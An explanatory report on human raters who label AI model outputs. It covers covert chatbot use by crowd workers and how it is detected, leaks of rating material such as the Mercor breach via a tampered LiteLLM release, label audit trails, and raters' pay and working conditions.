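The checks described so far assume that the person who submits a label also made the judgement. Some raters ask a chatbot instead, and how often depends heavily on the task and the platform. In 2023, researchers estimated that AI wrote at least a third of the summaries in a small Mechanical Turk study. The most direct evidence from Prolific, published in October 2026, puts AI help at about 1% of submissions. Neither study looked at preference or safety labels separately.

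### What a hidden model does to the labels

Developers pay people to judge a model's answers because they want human judgment. If a rater pastes two answers into ChatGPT and submits its choice, the developer gets a model's rating instead. The developer could have bought that rating directly for much less, and would have known which model produced it.

If three workers put the same item to the same chatbot, their votes are also no longer independent, and the buyer has in effect paid three times for one vote.

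When raters secretly use the same chatbot, they agree more often without judging anything more carefully. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of items when they work alone, and each agrees with a chatbot equally often. If each uses that chatbot on a random half of the items, both will use it on about a quarter of them, where their answers will match. Their overall agreement will then rise to about 78% (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.7).

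A rater who asks a chatbot only to check a date is a less clear case. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) warns that if consulting a chatbot shapes the rater's reasoning, it can introduce the model's systematic distortions into answers that still look human. NVIDIA bans its preference raters from using language models, which avoids the problem if they obey.

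### Evidence from writing tasks

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract. They trained a classifier on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed and summaries ChatGPT produced from the same instructions. The classifier labelled about 99% of test examples correctly.

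The researchers then ran the classifier on the 46 new summaries. It rated 21 (46%) as more likely AI-written than not, and 15 (33%) as AI-written with at least 98% probability. The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% comes from these two cut-offs. Because the sample is so small, the margin of error across the two estimates is much wider, from 20% to 61%. Keystroke records gave the classifier some support, since it marked as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

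The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reported that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had been using AI to complete their tasks. The study behind this figure supports it for only one task, which the researchers chose partly because it was laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

The same group tested countermeasures a few weeks later in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). They randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the summarising task. The table gives the estimated share of AI-written summaries.

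| Request to the worker | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect ("in your own words") | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct (do not use AI) | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request not to use AI with a hurdle cut estimated use by nearly half. With about 80 workers in each version, smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Asking workers afterwards wasn't a good substitute for detection, because only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

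The AI-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones (40% compared with 31%), so a buyer who screened workers on that measure would have favoured those who used a chatbot. But the AI-written summaries were much more similar to one another. Workers whom the researchers had directly asked not to use AI kept fewer key terms, even in summaries classified as human-written.

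In a study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero published in 2025, 34% of Prolific participants reported using language models for open-ended questions. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had noticed AI-written work, but this doesn't show how many workers or answers were involved. The survey was voluntary, and researchers worried about the problem may have been more likely to respond.

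Most of the 44 researchers had expected AI use, and 31 had taken precautions, usually a warning or attention checks. Ten had expected it but done nothing, half of them because they weren't sure what to do. After finding AI-written answers, 25 excluded them and six kept them without any special treatment.

The two most common clues, each named by 28 of the 44, were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Speed may be a poor clue. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded keystrokes and pasting while people answered a survey about drones. Those suspected of using AI typically took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is no evidence that AI users finish early.

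Xu and Malkin's mid-2025 survey also found a large difference between platforms. They suspected 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk of using AI, based on pasting patterns and admissions. The samples were small, and nobody knew which answers were really AI-written. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related network addresses, so some may have been working together, or one person may have used several accounts.

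### Choosing between two answers

Most clues that a rater used AI disappear when the rater only clicks on the better answer, because a click has no writing style and the rater has nothing to paste into the form. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) notes that existing detectors are meant for long texts, but it also found that patterns across one person's answers can help detect AI use.

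A written reason for each choice gives the buyer text to examine, but it may not show whether a person or a chatbot made the choice. In Xu and Malkin's study, only 67% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Three current chatbots answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the writing and then clicked carelessly on the choices themselves. A rater who did that with preference labels would submit careless choices with fluent reasons.

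The strongest evidence on whether workers choose to use AI comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with records of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. They used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had helped with the task. In a check of 100 submissions, its judgments agreed with human judgments at a kappa of 0.76.

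About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions. Surveys in which a third of people report using AI count anyone who has used it once, which may explain much of the gap between their figures and low rates like this 1%. About 53% of the assisted submissions included a choice, rating or other fixed answer, so workers don't use chatbots only for writing.

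The 1% covers studies of every kind, and the rate for comparing chatbot answers could be quite different. AI help was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and carefully comparing two long answers can take a while. The researchers also saw only ChatGPT use, although about three-quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. But choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the estimate. In *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026), 6% of 1,201 German Prolific workers said they used AI to write answers or pick multiple-choice options, but the question didn't separate these two uses.

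If raters hand near 1% of model comparisons to a chatbot, this will seldom change which model wins. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 54% of comparisons, but the chatbot picks A in only 30%. A's share falls to 53.8% if the chatbot supplies 1% of the labels, and to 46.8% if it supplies 30%. B wins once the chatbot supplies more than about 17%.

An average can hide heavy AI use by a few workers. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. In Anthropic's 2022 project, about 20 workers supplied 80% of the early labels. If an average worker in that group had handed everything to a chatbot, roughly 4% of the early labels would have been AI-generated.

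A buyer could look for raters who copy a chatbot by comparing each rater's choices with those of popular chatbots. Suppose honest raters match a chatbot on 70% of items and copiers match it on 95%. If the buyer flags anyone who matches on at least 18 of 20 items, it will catch 92% of copiers but also flag about 3.5% of honest raters. In a pool of 1,000 people with ten copiers, the buyer would flag about nine copiers and 35 honest raters. With 200 items per rater the two groups would hardly overlap, so the check works better for teams whose members stay long enough to rate that many. Someone who uses a chatbot only occasionally would still be hard to spot.

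### Fully automated respondents

In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that could complete surveys by itself and pass for a person. He concluded that researchers could no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human, according to the abstract reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

His work showed that this was possible but didn't measure how often it happens. Gordon and colleagues looked for automated respondents among 5,200 participants from ten platforms in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). They flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk as automated and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses were poor and looked more like the output of older scripts than of modern chatbots. The quality of human respondents differed between types of platform,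 and this mattered several times more than automated respondents or AI-assisted answers did.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which a detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and cleared all 124 completed by people. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. Westwood, who declined to take part, objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and that outsiders couldn't test the detector.

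Another preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed. They may have paid closer attention than people at home, so some of those who failed online could be careless humans. Until someone runs both sets of tests on the same participants, a developer shouldn't assume the 1% figure applies to its own platform.

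### Are managed teams safer?

Hiring raters through a vendor doesn't guarantee that anyone supervises them. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into a Scale AI programme meant to provide Google with experts. According to internal documents, between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors flooded the programme with spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that nobody verified degrees, that there were too few reviewers to catch everyone, and that some people returned after being removed.

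Supervisors were told to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI detector. How well it worked there is unknown, but GPTZero, a similar commercial tool, had detected only six of ten ChatGPT summaries in the 2023 Mechanical Turk study. A Scale AI spokesperson said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. The spokesperson thus accepted that there was spam to remove but disputed that Google received it. Neither Inc. nor Scale AI gave a rate that could be compared with Prolific's.

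The programme used many loosely checked contractors, so it is weak evidence about a small team whose supervisor knows each rater. Anonymous spam is harder in such a team, and raters risk losing a steady job. But raters often work from home, and a supervisor who audits finished labels can't see whether a chatbot chose them, so plausible chatbot labels will pass the audit.

### Identity checks, supervision and monitoring

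Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts, but people can lend or sell a verified one. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters joined online groups that traded accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contractors, and on other platforms, including Prolific. A broker in Kenya asked a reporter posing as a Spanish resident for the details needed to open an account, and planned to disguise his own location. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so they didn't find out whether it would have approved the account. When they tried to buy an account, the seller took $100 and delivered nothing.

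Other people they contacted did seem to be working on borrowed accounts. One showed them a Canadian account and said its owner gave him half the earnings. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so its checks evidently catch some of these accounts. Outlier replied that it requires every contributor to pass identity verification, monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts.

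Even a perfect identity check can't stop a verified rater from using a chatbot. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company combines identity verification with a check for automated respondents, introduced in February 2026, and refunds twice the cost of any response in which an AI agent is detected. Its separate detector for AI-assisted answers covers only free text, so it misses AI use when raters just click the output they prefer.

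Monitoring software can record pasting and switching between windows, but not a question typed into a phone. Blocking paste can also lower the quality of responses. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Keystroke records were missing for about another 14% of participants, some of whom may have disabled the software. The estimate of AI use fell from the earlier 84% to at least 27.5%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers could no longer use pasting as evidence.

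Monitoring can also lead to false accusations. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes exposed spreadsheets that labelled some contractors as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned". A developer should therefore ask for a second kind of evidence before it dismisses anyone. But a developer that does nothing may pay for work that breaks its rules. Sehgal's study had payment decisions for 60 submissions known to have used AI despite an explicit ban, and workers were paid for all of them.

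A supervised workplace offers the most direct control, since the employer can block chatbots on its computers and keep phones out of the room. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with laboratory participants and AI agents, and found high-quality responses on some online platforms but not others. The paper recommends a cheaper approach, recruiting widely for a first study and inviting back only people who gave good answers.

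For rating work, that first study needs test items that popular chatbots get wrong and careful people get right. Otherwise, a rater who copies from a good chatbot may get one of the best scores and be invited back.

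## Where does confidential material leak?

The best-documented leaks from rating work happened at vendors, which often hold material from several developers. In March 2026, for instance, an intruder downloaded data from Mercor, an expert marketplace that works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Individual raters can leak material too, but developers rarely discover these leaks because they can't tell when someone photographs a screen. Even a rater who only asks a chatbot for help with a label passes unreleased material to the company that runs the chatbot.

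### What a leak would cost

Raters must see the answers they judge, and they usually see the user's request and the rubric as well. The platform or vendor also holds information about the raters.

| Material | What a leak could cost |
|---|---|
| Unreleased answers | Rivals learn what the next model can do and may train their own models on its answers |
| Users' conversations | Strangers read about medical, legal or work problems that users thought were private |
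| Private test questions | Later models may have seen the questions, which inflates their scores |
| Rubrics | Rivals learn what the developer rewards, and users learn how to get around a safety rule |
| Hazardous answers | Someone may follow the instructions, for example to make a poison |
| Raters' personal data | Criminals can use it for fraud, and nobody can change their face like a password |

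If test questions or a rubric leak, a developer can spend time and money replacing them, but it can't undo the leak of a user's medical history or working instructions for a poison.

Leaked test questions are harder to notice than the other losses. If they end up on a public web page, later models may learn the answers from it. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score about 68% (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60). On a test of 500 questions, chance moves a score by only about four points in either direction, so the developer would probably mistake the extra eight points for real progress. To check, the developer could set aside some questions that only its own researchers have graded and see whether the model does worse on those.

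Raters who secretly use chatbots could expose some questions without intending to. If raters used a chatbot for 1% of their judgements, in line with Sehgal's figure for submissions on Prolific, they would expose about 30 questions in a test of 1,000 with three raters per question. Whether the chatbot's developer then trains on those questions depends on the developer's policy and the rater's settings.

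### Many small leaks or a few large ones

An open crowd shows material to many people, but each sees little of it. Suppose three raters grade each of 1,000 test questions, and one rater in a hundred leaks everything they see.

| | Open crowd | Managed team |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 150 | 12 |
| Questions each rater sees | 20 | 250 |
| Chance that at least one rater leaks | 78% | 11% |
| Average number of questions leaked | About 30 | About 30 |

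Raters view questions 3,000 times in both cases, so the average loss is the same. The damage from leaked test questions depends on how many get out, so the crowd is no worse for them unless its members are more likely to leak. But every rater sees the whole rubric, so a single leak exposes it, and that is much more likely with the crowd.

Buyers who use crowd platforms have few ways to prevent leaks. The work appears on the worker's own device, and a confidentiality agreement is hard to enforce against someone the buyer knows only by account number. With a vetted panel, an account can at least be traced to a person. The buyer can also remove users' names, hide which model wrote an answer, or split up a long conversation, though raters who see only part of a conversation may judge it less accurately.

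A managed team allows stronger controls. Raters can sign contracts under their own names and use accounts that open only their current items. The manager can log who opened what, and give each rater a slightly different wording of the material so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. Company computers can block copying, but only a supervised room without phones stops someone from photographing the screen. Such a room is expensive, and impossible if raters work from home, so a developer might reserve it for hazardous answers and users' conversations.

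### Documents that anyone could open

These controls only help if the vendor uses them. In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic, the reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Other files contained contractors' email addresses and pay details. Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents, and so could have changed the raters' instructions and spoiled the labels.

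A Scale AI spokesperson said the company was investigating and had stopped users from sharing its documents publicly. There was no sign that the open files had led to a break-in. Meta declined to comment, and Google and xAI didn't immediately respond.

Surge AI had a smaller leak that year. Futurism reports that Inc. magazine found a set of the company's safety guidelines covering medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence. Surge took the document down after Inc. contacted the company. It said the guidelines were several years old and only for internal research, although someone had updated them as recently as July 2024.

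NVIDIA publishes its rubric for preference raters, so secrecy evidently isn't essential for every kind of rating work.

### How the intruder reached Mercor

The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect applications to different companies' models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) and Mercor's own statements describe roughly this sequence:

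1. A hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a security scanner, and obtained the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM.
2. The group used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about 40 minutes.
3. On any computer that installed them, the malware searched for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.
4. An intruder got into some of Mercor's systems between March 24 and 30 and downloaded data.

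Forty minutes was long enough to affect thousands of companies because LiteLLM gets about 97 million downloads a month. That is about 90,000 every 40 minutes, though not all of them would fetch the newest version. The Next Web dates the malicious versions to March 27, but March 24 is more likely, since Mercor's intruder was already inside by then. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) also reports that LiteLLM had frozen new releases by March 25. A later audit of earlier releases, back to version 1.78.0, found no other malicious ones.

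### What Mercor confirmed and what others claimed

Mercor confirmed at the end of March that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then published samples of what it claimed was Mercor's data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the samples appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

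The company published the results of its investigation on June 25. Its account is much narrower than the claims made by the attackers and by people suing the company:

| | Mercor's account | Claims by others |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Malware in LiteLLM | A stolen login for Mercor's private network |
| Amount taken | An intruder downloaded data; no size given | About 4 terabytes: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents |
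| People affected | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected | More than 40,000 |
| Developers' material | "Very limited" impact | Data sets and training methods of several developers |

Mercor and its critics could both be right about the number of people affected, because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. Neither Mercor's June update (2026) nor its letter to those affected, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), gives a number. The company found no evidence that the stolen data had been used for fraud, and it offered two years of credit monitoring. It also said that no employee data was affected, but the experts who do the rating are contractors, not employees.

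Mercor says customers lost little because many of them run the work on their own platforms. This is a sensible control, since the vendor can then supply raters without storing every item they see. But raters also need somewhere to ask questions and discuss the rubric. TechInformed reports that Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion among the tools its projects can use. If the published Slack messages are genuine and raters discussed their tasks there, a developer's methods could have leaked even if its test questions stayed on its own platform.

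### How the developers responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely after a data breach. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) cites a WIRED report that OpenAI continued its projects while investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data. The Next Web understood that Google was also assessing the damage. Anthropic declined to comment to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

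In June, Mercor wrote that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us over the last few months". Yet Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has ended its work with the company after a security review. Both can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, or if Meta increased its work before leaving, which is unlikely given the pause. No developer has published an account of what it lost, so outsiders can't check Mercor's claim that the impact was very limited.

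### The lawsuits over contractors' data

Contractors began suing Mercor on April 1. HR Dive describes four cases in a California federal court, with claims that include negligence and breach of privacy. By April 23 there were at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). A case in Texas also names the company behind LiteLLM, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

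Some of the complaints go beyond the breach. In *Ananthula v. Mercor*, filed on April 21, contractors allege that Mercor stored their recorded interviews, facial biometrics, background checks, and screenshots of their personal devices taken by the monitoring software Insightful. Hausfeld, one of the law firms that brought the case, says on its page *Mercor Data Breach* that the intruder took about four terabytes of such data. Plaintiffs also allege that Mercor shared monitoring data with its clients and used interviews to train AI models. Mercor calls the lawsuits' claims speculative and says it complies with all relevant laws.

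Vendors monitor screens partly to catch secret chatbot use. The alleged screenshots matter to developers as well as contractors because a screenshot of a rater at work may show the developer's answers and rubric. The vendor would then hold copies of this material even if the developer kept the originals on its own platform.

Monitoring software can build up a large archive of screenshots. If it takes one every ten minutes, 1,000 raters who each work 20 hours a week will produce more than six million a year. Deleting each one after 30 days would still leave about half a million for an intruder to find at any time. A developer should ask how long its vendor keeps screenshots and who can open them.

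Another allegation is that Mercor trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Experts often know confidential information from their other jobs, so a rating project can also bring another company's secrets into a developer's data.

ClaimsHero, a law firm looking for clients in the case, writes that Mercor's agreement with its contractors sends disputes to private arbitration. The courts may therefore never establish what the intruder took.

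### Which risks management reduces

Good management mainly reduces leaks by individual raters, because fewer people see the material and the manager knows who they are. It doesn't prevent a break-in at the vendor, which can expose several developers at once. The Mercor breach is evidence that storing so much in one place is dangerous, but it is weak evidence about supervised teams, because Mercor is a marketplace with nearly five million experts. Any large platform that verifies its workers' identities has to protect similar records.

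A change in a vendor's ownership can also put a developer's material at risk, even without a breach. According to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale AI in June 2025, after Meta invested in the vendor. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, a developer in that position has to trust a company partly owned by a competitor to keep its rubrics secret.

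Confidential material can leak within a company even when it uses an in-house team instead of outside vendors. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) describes a programme that collected detailed records of employees' activity to improve Meta's AI systems. Meta paused it after the data became visible across the company. The programme didn't involve rating, but an in-house rating team could have the same problem if its managers don't restrict access.

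### Is anyone counting the leaks?

No one seems to have systematically counted leaks from rating work. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents, but it has at least two entries for the Mercor breach, so counting entries would overstate the number of breaches. *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (OECD, 2026) covers the attack, and *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (OECD) covers the court cases. The summaries in both entries were written by AI, and the first presents the loss of customers' data and AI training information as fact, without giving Mercor's narrower account.

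Official notices also cover only some leaks. American states require companies to tell people when someone steals certain kinds of personal data, and Mercor's letter is on a Massachusetts government website. These laws don't cover a stolen rubric or test set, so a vendor may tell only the developer that owned it. Journalists also pay more attention to billion-dollar vendors than to a crowd worker who copies twenty questions. The known cases therefore can't show whether crowds or managed teams leak more often.

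A developer can watch for leaks of its own material by giving each vendor a few different invented questions with arbitrary answers, such as the birthday of a person who doesn't exist. If a later model from another company answers one of those questions correctly, the developer will know which vendor's copy leaked.

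## Who answers for the labels and for the raters?

A developer is responsible for the labels it uses, but it often can't find out who made a particular label or which version of the rubric that person followed. Responsibility for raters' working conditions is divided, because the company that writes the rules may not be the one that employs the raters. Poor conditions can harm the labels too, because a rater with five minutes, a vague rubric and nobody to ask will make mistakes that later look like carelessness.

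### Tracing one disputed label

In the earlier paracetamol example, the user wrote "I can't go on like this" two messages before asking about the dose. A doctor outside the company might object if the developer's data set labelled the chatbot's answer safe.

The developer should start with what the rater saw. If the form displayed only the last question and answer, the rater couldn't have known about the earlier message, and whoever designed the form is at fault. If the rater saw everything, the developer needs the rubric from that day, because the rule about self-harm may be newer than the label. If the rule was already there, either the rater missed it or a reviewer changed a correct label. If everyone followed the rubric, the doctor's disagreement is with the person who approved it. Retraining the rater would help only if the rater missed the rule.

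Recording the rubric version with each label also makes corrections less work. If raters made 8,000 of a data set's 50,000 labels under a faulty rule, the developer can recheck just those 8,000 instead of searching all 50,000.

The trail tends to break in different places under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Rater | Rubric version | Reviewer | Person who approved the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
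| Open marketplace | An account number | The buyer's copy, if it kept one | Often nobody, because a vote decided | Someone at the buyer |
| Vetted panel | The platform can trace the account to a person | The buyer's copy, if it kept one | Often nobody, because a vote decided | Someone at the buyer |
| Expert marketplace | The firm knows the person | Changes may be scattered across chat messages | Another contractor, perhaps on a different team | A client whose name the rater may not know |
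| Vendor-run team | The vendor or its subcontractor knows | The vendor's records | The vendor's senior staff | Unclear if vendor and developer wrote the rule together |
| In-house team | The developer knows | The developer's records | The developer's staff | Unclear if a supervisor settled it in conversation |

These are only typical weak points, and a buyer who keeps good records of a crowd project can have a better audit trail than a careless in-house team. But Mechanical Turk has closed, so a buyer who has only account numbers from it can no longer contact the workers through the platform.

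Subcontracting adds companies between the model developer and the rater. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, links Google and Microsoft to 15 data-work vendors each. One of Google's vendors is GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports that at least seven staffing firms supply GlobalLogic with some of its raters. A query about one label might therefore have to pass through three companies.

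Raters may have just as much trouble reaching the developer. According to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, Mercor did not tell its experts whose models they were training. An expert who thought a client's rule was dangerous could complain only to Mercor.

### What an outsider would need to check a label

A general description of the labelling process can't settle a dispute about one answer. For that, the documentation would have to include:

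- the item exactly as the rater saw it
- every label from before voting or adjudication, with a code for each rater
- the rubric version, with the date and reason for each change
- the reviewer's decision and the reason for it
- the job title of the person who approved the rule
- the time allowed, how pay depended on speed, and whether raters could skip items or consult a chatbot

Working conditions belong on this list because two data sets can have the same rubric and similar rater agreement even if only one group of raters had time to check facts.

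Replacing raters' names with codes doesn't protect their privacy in a very small team. NVIDIA's *AEGIS* team had 12 people, so anyone who knew them could probably match the codes to names if the data also gave each rater's age, religion and ethnicity. A developer could publish the codes alone and show the personal details to an independent auditor. The auditor should also be able to question raters. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that confidentiality agreements are widespread and that workers fear breaking them, so the developer and vendor would have to waive them for the audit.

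### Too little time and unclear targets

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. AWU-CWA was also organising raters at GlobalLogic, one of the main employers in the sample. Some respondents moderated content or wrote text. The percentages therefore describe these 160 people, not American raters in general. The researchers didn't check any labels, so their evidence about quality comes from what workers told them.

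About 69% of respondents had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker at the vendor Telus described getting five minutes' pay to check a YouTube video for rule violations, even if it was three hours long. At normal speed, a rater who marked that video safe after five minutes would have seen less than 3% of it. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* had already described raters reviewing answers from Google's Bard chatbot very quickly in 2023.

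A third of respondents said they frequently escalated or skipped tasks because of the time limits. This may prevent some careless labels, but it also leaves the longest items to raters who are willing to rush them.

Pay rules can also bias the results of safety tests. A former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform described two-hour tasks in which raters tried to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. That gives raters a reason to report a doubtful case as misbehaviour, which would make the model look less safe than it is.

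Only 14% of respondents considered the standards for keeping their job completely clear. One said it was impossible to improve when nobody explained why a task had failed. Vendors may also remove good raters by mistake. About 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay, and one Outlier worker's suspension lasted three months before a manager reversed it. The former worker writing for Tech Policy Press said that, on Mechanical Turk, faulty algorithms suspended accounts and buyers rejected finished work in bulk.

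In the survey, 46% of respondents said that, several times a week or more, they got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. This is a fairer figure than the 87% who, according to the survey's summary, "regularly" got such tasks. The detailed answers add up to 83%, including 37% who chose "at least once per month", which isn't very regular.

Training was unpaid for 26% of respondents overall and 56% of independent contractors, and 53% got no pay for qualification tests. A rater in Ohio said that vendors only "suggest" training to avoid paying for it. OpenAI paid its raters for training in 2020, and a developer that wants every rater to learn the rubric has good reason to do the same.

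### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

In December 2024, Google changed its instructions for prompts outside a rater's competence, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Raters at GlobalLogic could previously skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Under the new rule, they had to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the subject.

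Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but in aggregate help measure how well its systems work. The reply is reasonable if the form has separate questions for format and accuracy, because Google can then ignore a non-expert's answer about accuracy. If the form asks which answer is better overall, raters may prefer a neatly formatted but false medical answer. The rater's note helps only if someone reads it before counting the ratings, and Google didn't say in its reply whether anyone does.

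Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that raters were told to ask Gemini when they didn't know something. If that's right, managers had raters consult a Google model while working on Google's models. A developer that bans chatbots on crowd platforms should therefore check whether its vendor's supervisors recommend using them.

Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to be 97% accurate while forbidding them to ask one another too many questions. Another worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the written instructions for meeting the same target didn't cover the range of answers raters saw. GlobalLogic organised its raters as a managed team, but by these accounts it discouraged the questions that show supervisors where a rubric is unclear. It also laid off hundreds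 of workers in early 2025 and lost whatever they had learned on the job.

The restrictions came during a dispute over pay. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes a federal complaint in which the union accuses GlobalLogic of banning discussion of wages on its internal forums and of firing Ricardo Levario, who led a team of raters, for raising the subject. GlobalLogic didn't immediately comment to Eidelson and declined to comment to Fraizer, whose account relies heavily on union members.

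Google told Eidelson that Hitachi employs the raters and is responsible for their working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers' compliance with a code of conduct. Even if Google is right about who employs the raters, it sets rules for the ratings, including which prompts raters may skip, so it shares responsibility for labels that those rules make worse.

### Better-paid experts have some of the same problems

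The Turkish news site Bianet spoke to "Victoria", a communications expert who rated for a leading AI laboratory through an expert marketplace in 2026. The client sharply cut the time for each task, and she was not paid for tasks that ran over. The number of workers on the project tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. Guidelines kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. If nobody recorded the changes, the client can't tell which labels were made under which guidelines.

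Projects also end without warning. Another expert told Bianet that he and 29 colleagues learned by email that their two-year project for the Russian company Yandex was over. In *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, Vermes describes a woman with a doctorate whose $55-an-hour work through Mercor ended after about two weeks. When a project closes suddenly, the raters lose their income, and the developer may be unable to ask them about a disputed label or have them rate the same items again.

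Some experts are satisfied. In El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, a Florida social worker reports earning as much from 20 hours a week with Mercor as from 40 hours in her school job. Hundreds of people work on her project, with one team writing tasks for the model and another reviewing its answers. Journalists chose all these cases, so they can't show how common either experience is. Futurism quotes a reply from Mercor about its data breach, but not about how it treats workers.

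### Who looks at the worst material?

Fraizer recounts a 2023 *Time* magazine report that OpenAI had paid contractors in Kenya less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content. They worked for Sama, which SOMO lists among the outsourcing firms that typically employ or contract workers to provide a service to clients, so the case concerns a managed workforce rather than an anonymous crowd. Fraizer adds that the workers also rated content for Meta and lost their jobs when they tried to organise. A lawsuit against Meta was still under way in May 2025.

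Developers still need people for this kind of work. Rojas explains in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that a model can learn to write autopsy reports only after people have sorted and annotated thousands of crime-scene images.

Protection for raters depends largely on the employer. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. A worker at Telus feared that opting out would leave them without work. At GlobalLogic, a rater who worked with hateful and violent material declined to sign a waiver acknowledging the risk to her mental health. The company did not press her to sign, according to Fraizer, but her conditions stayed the same.

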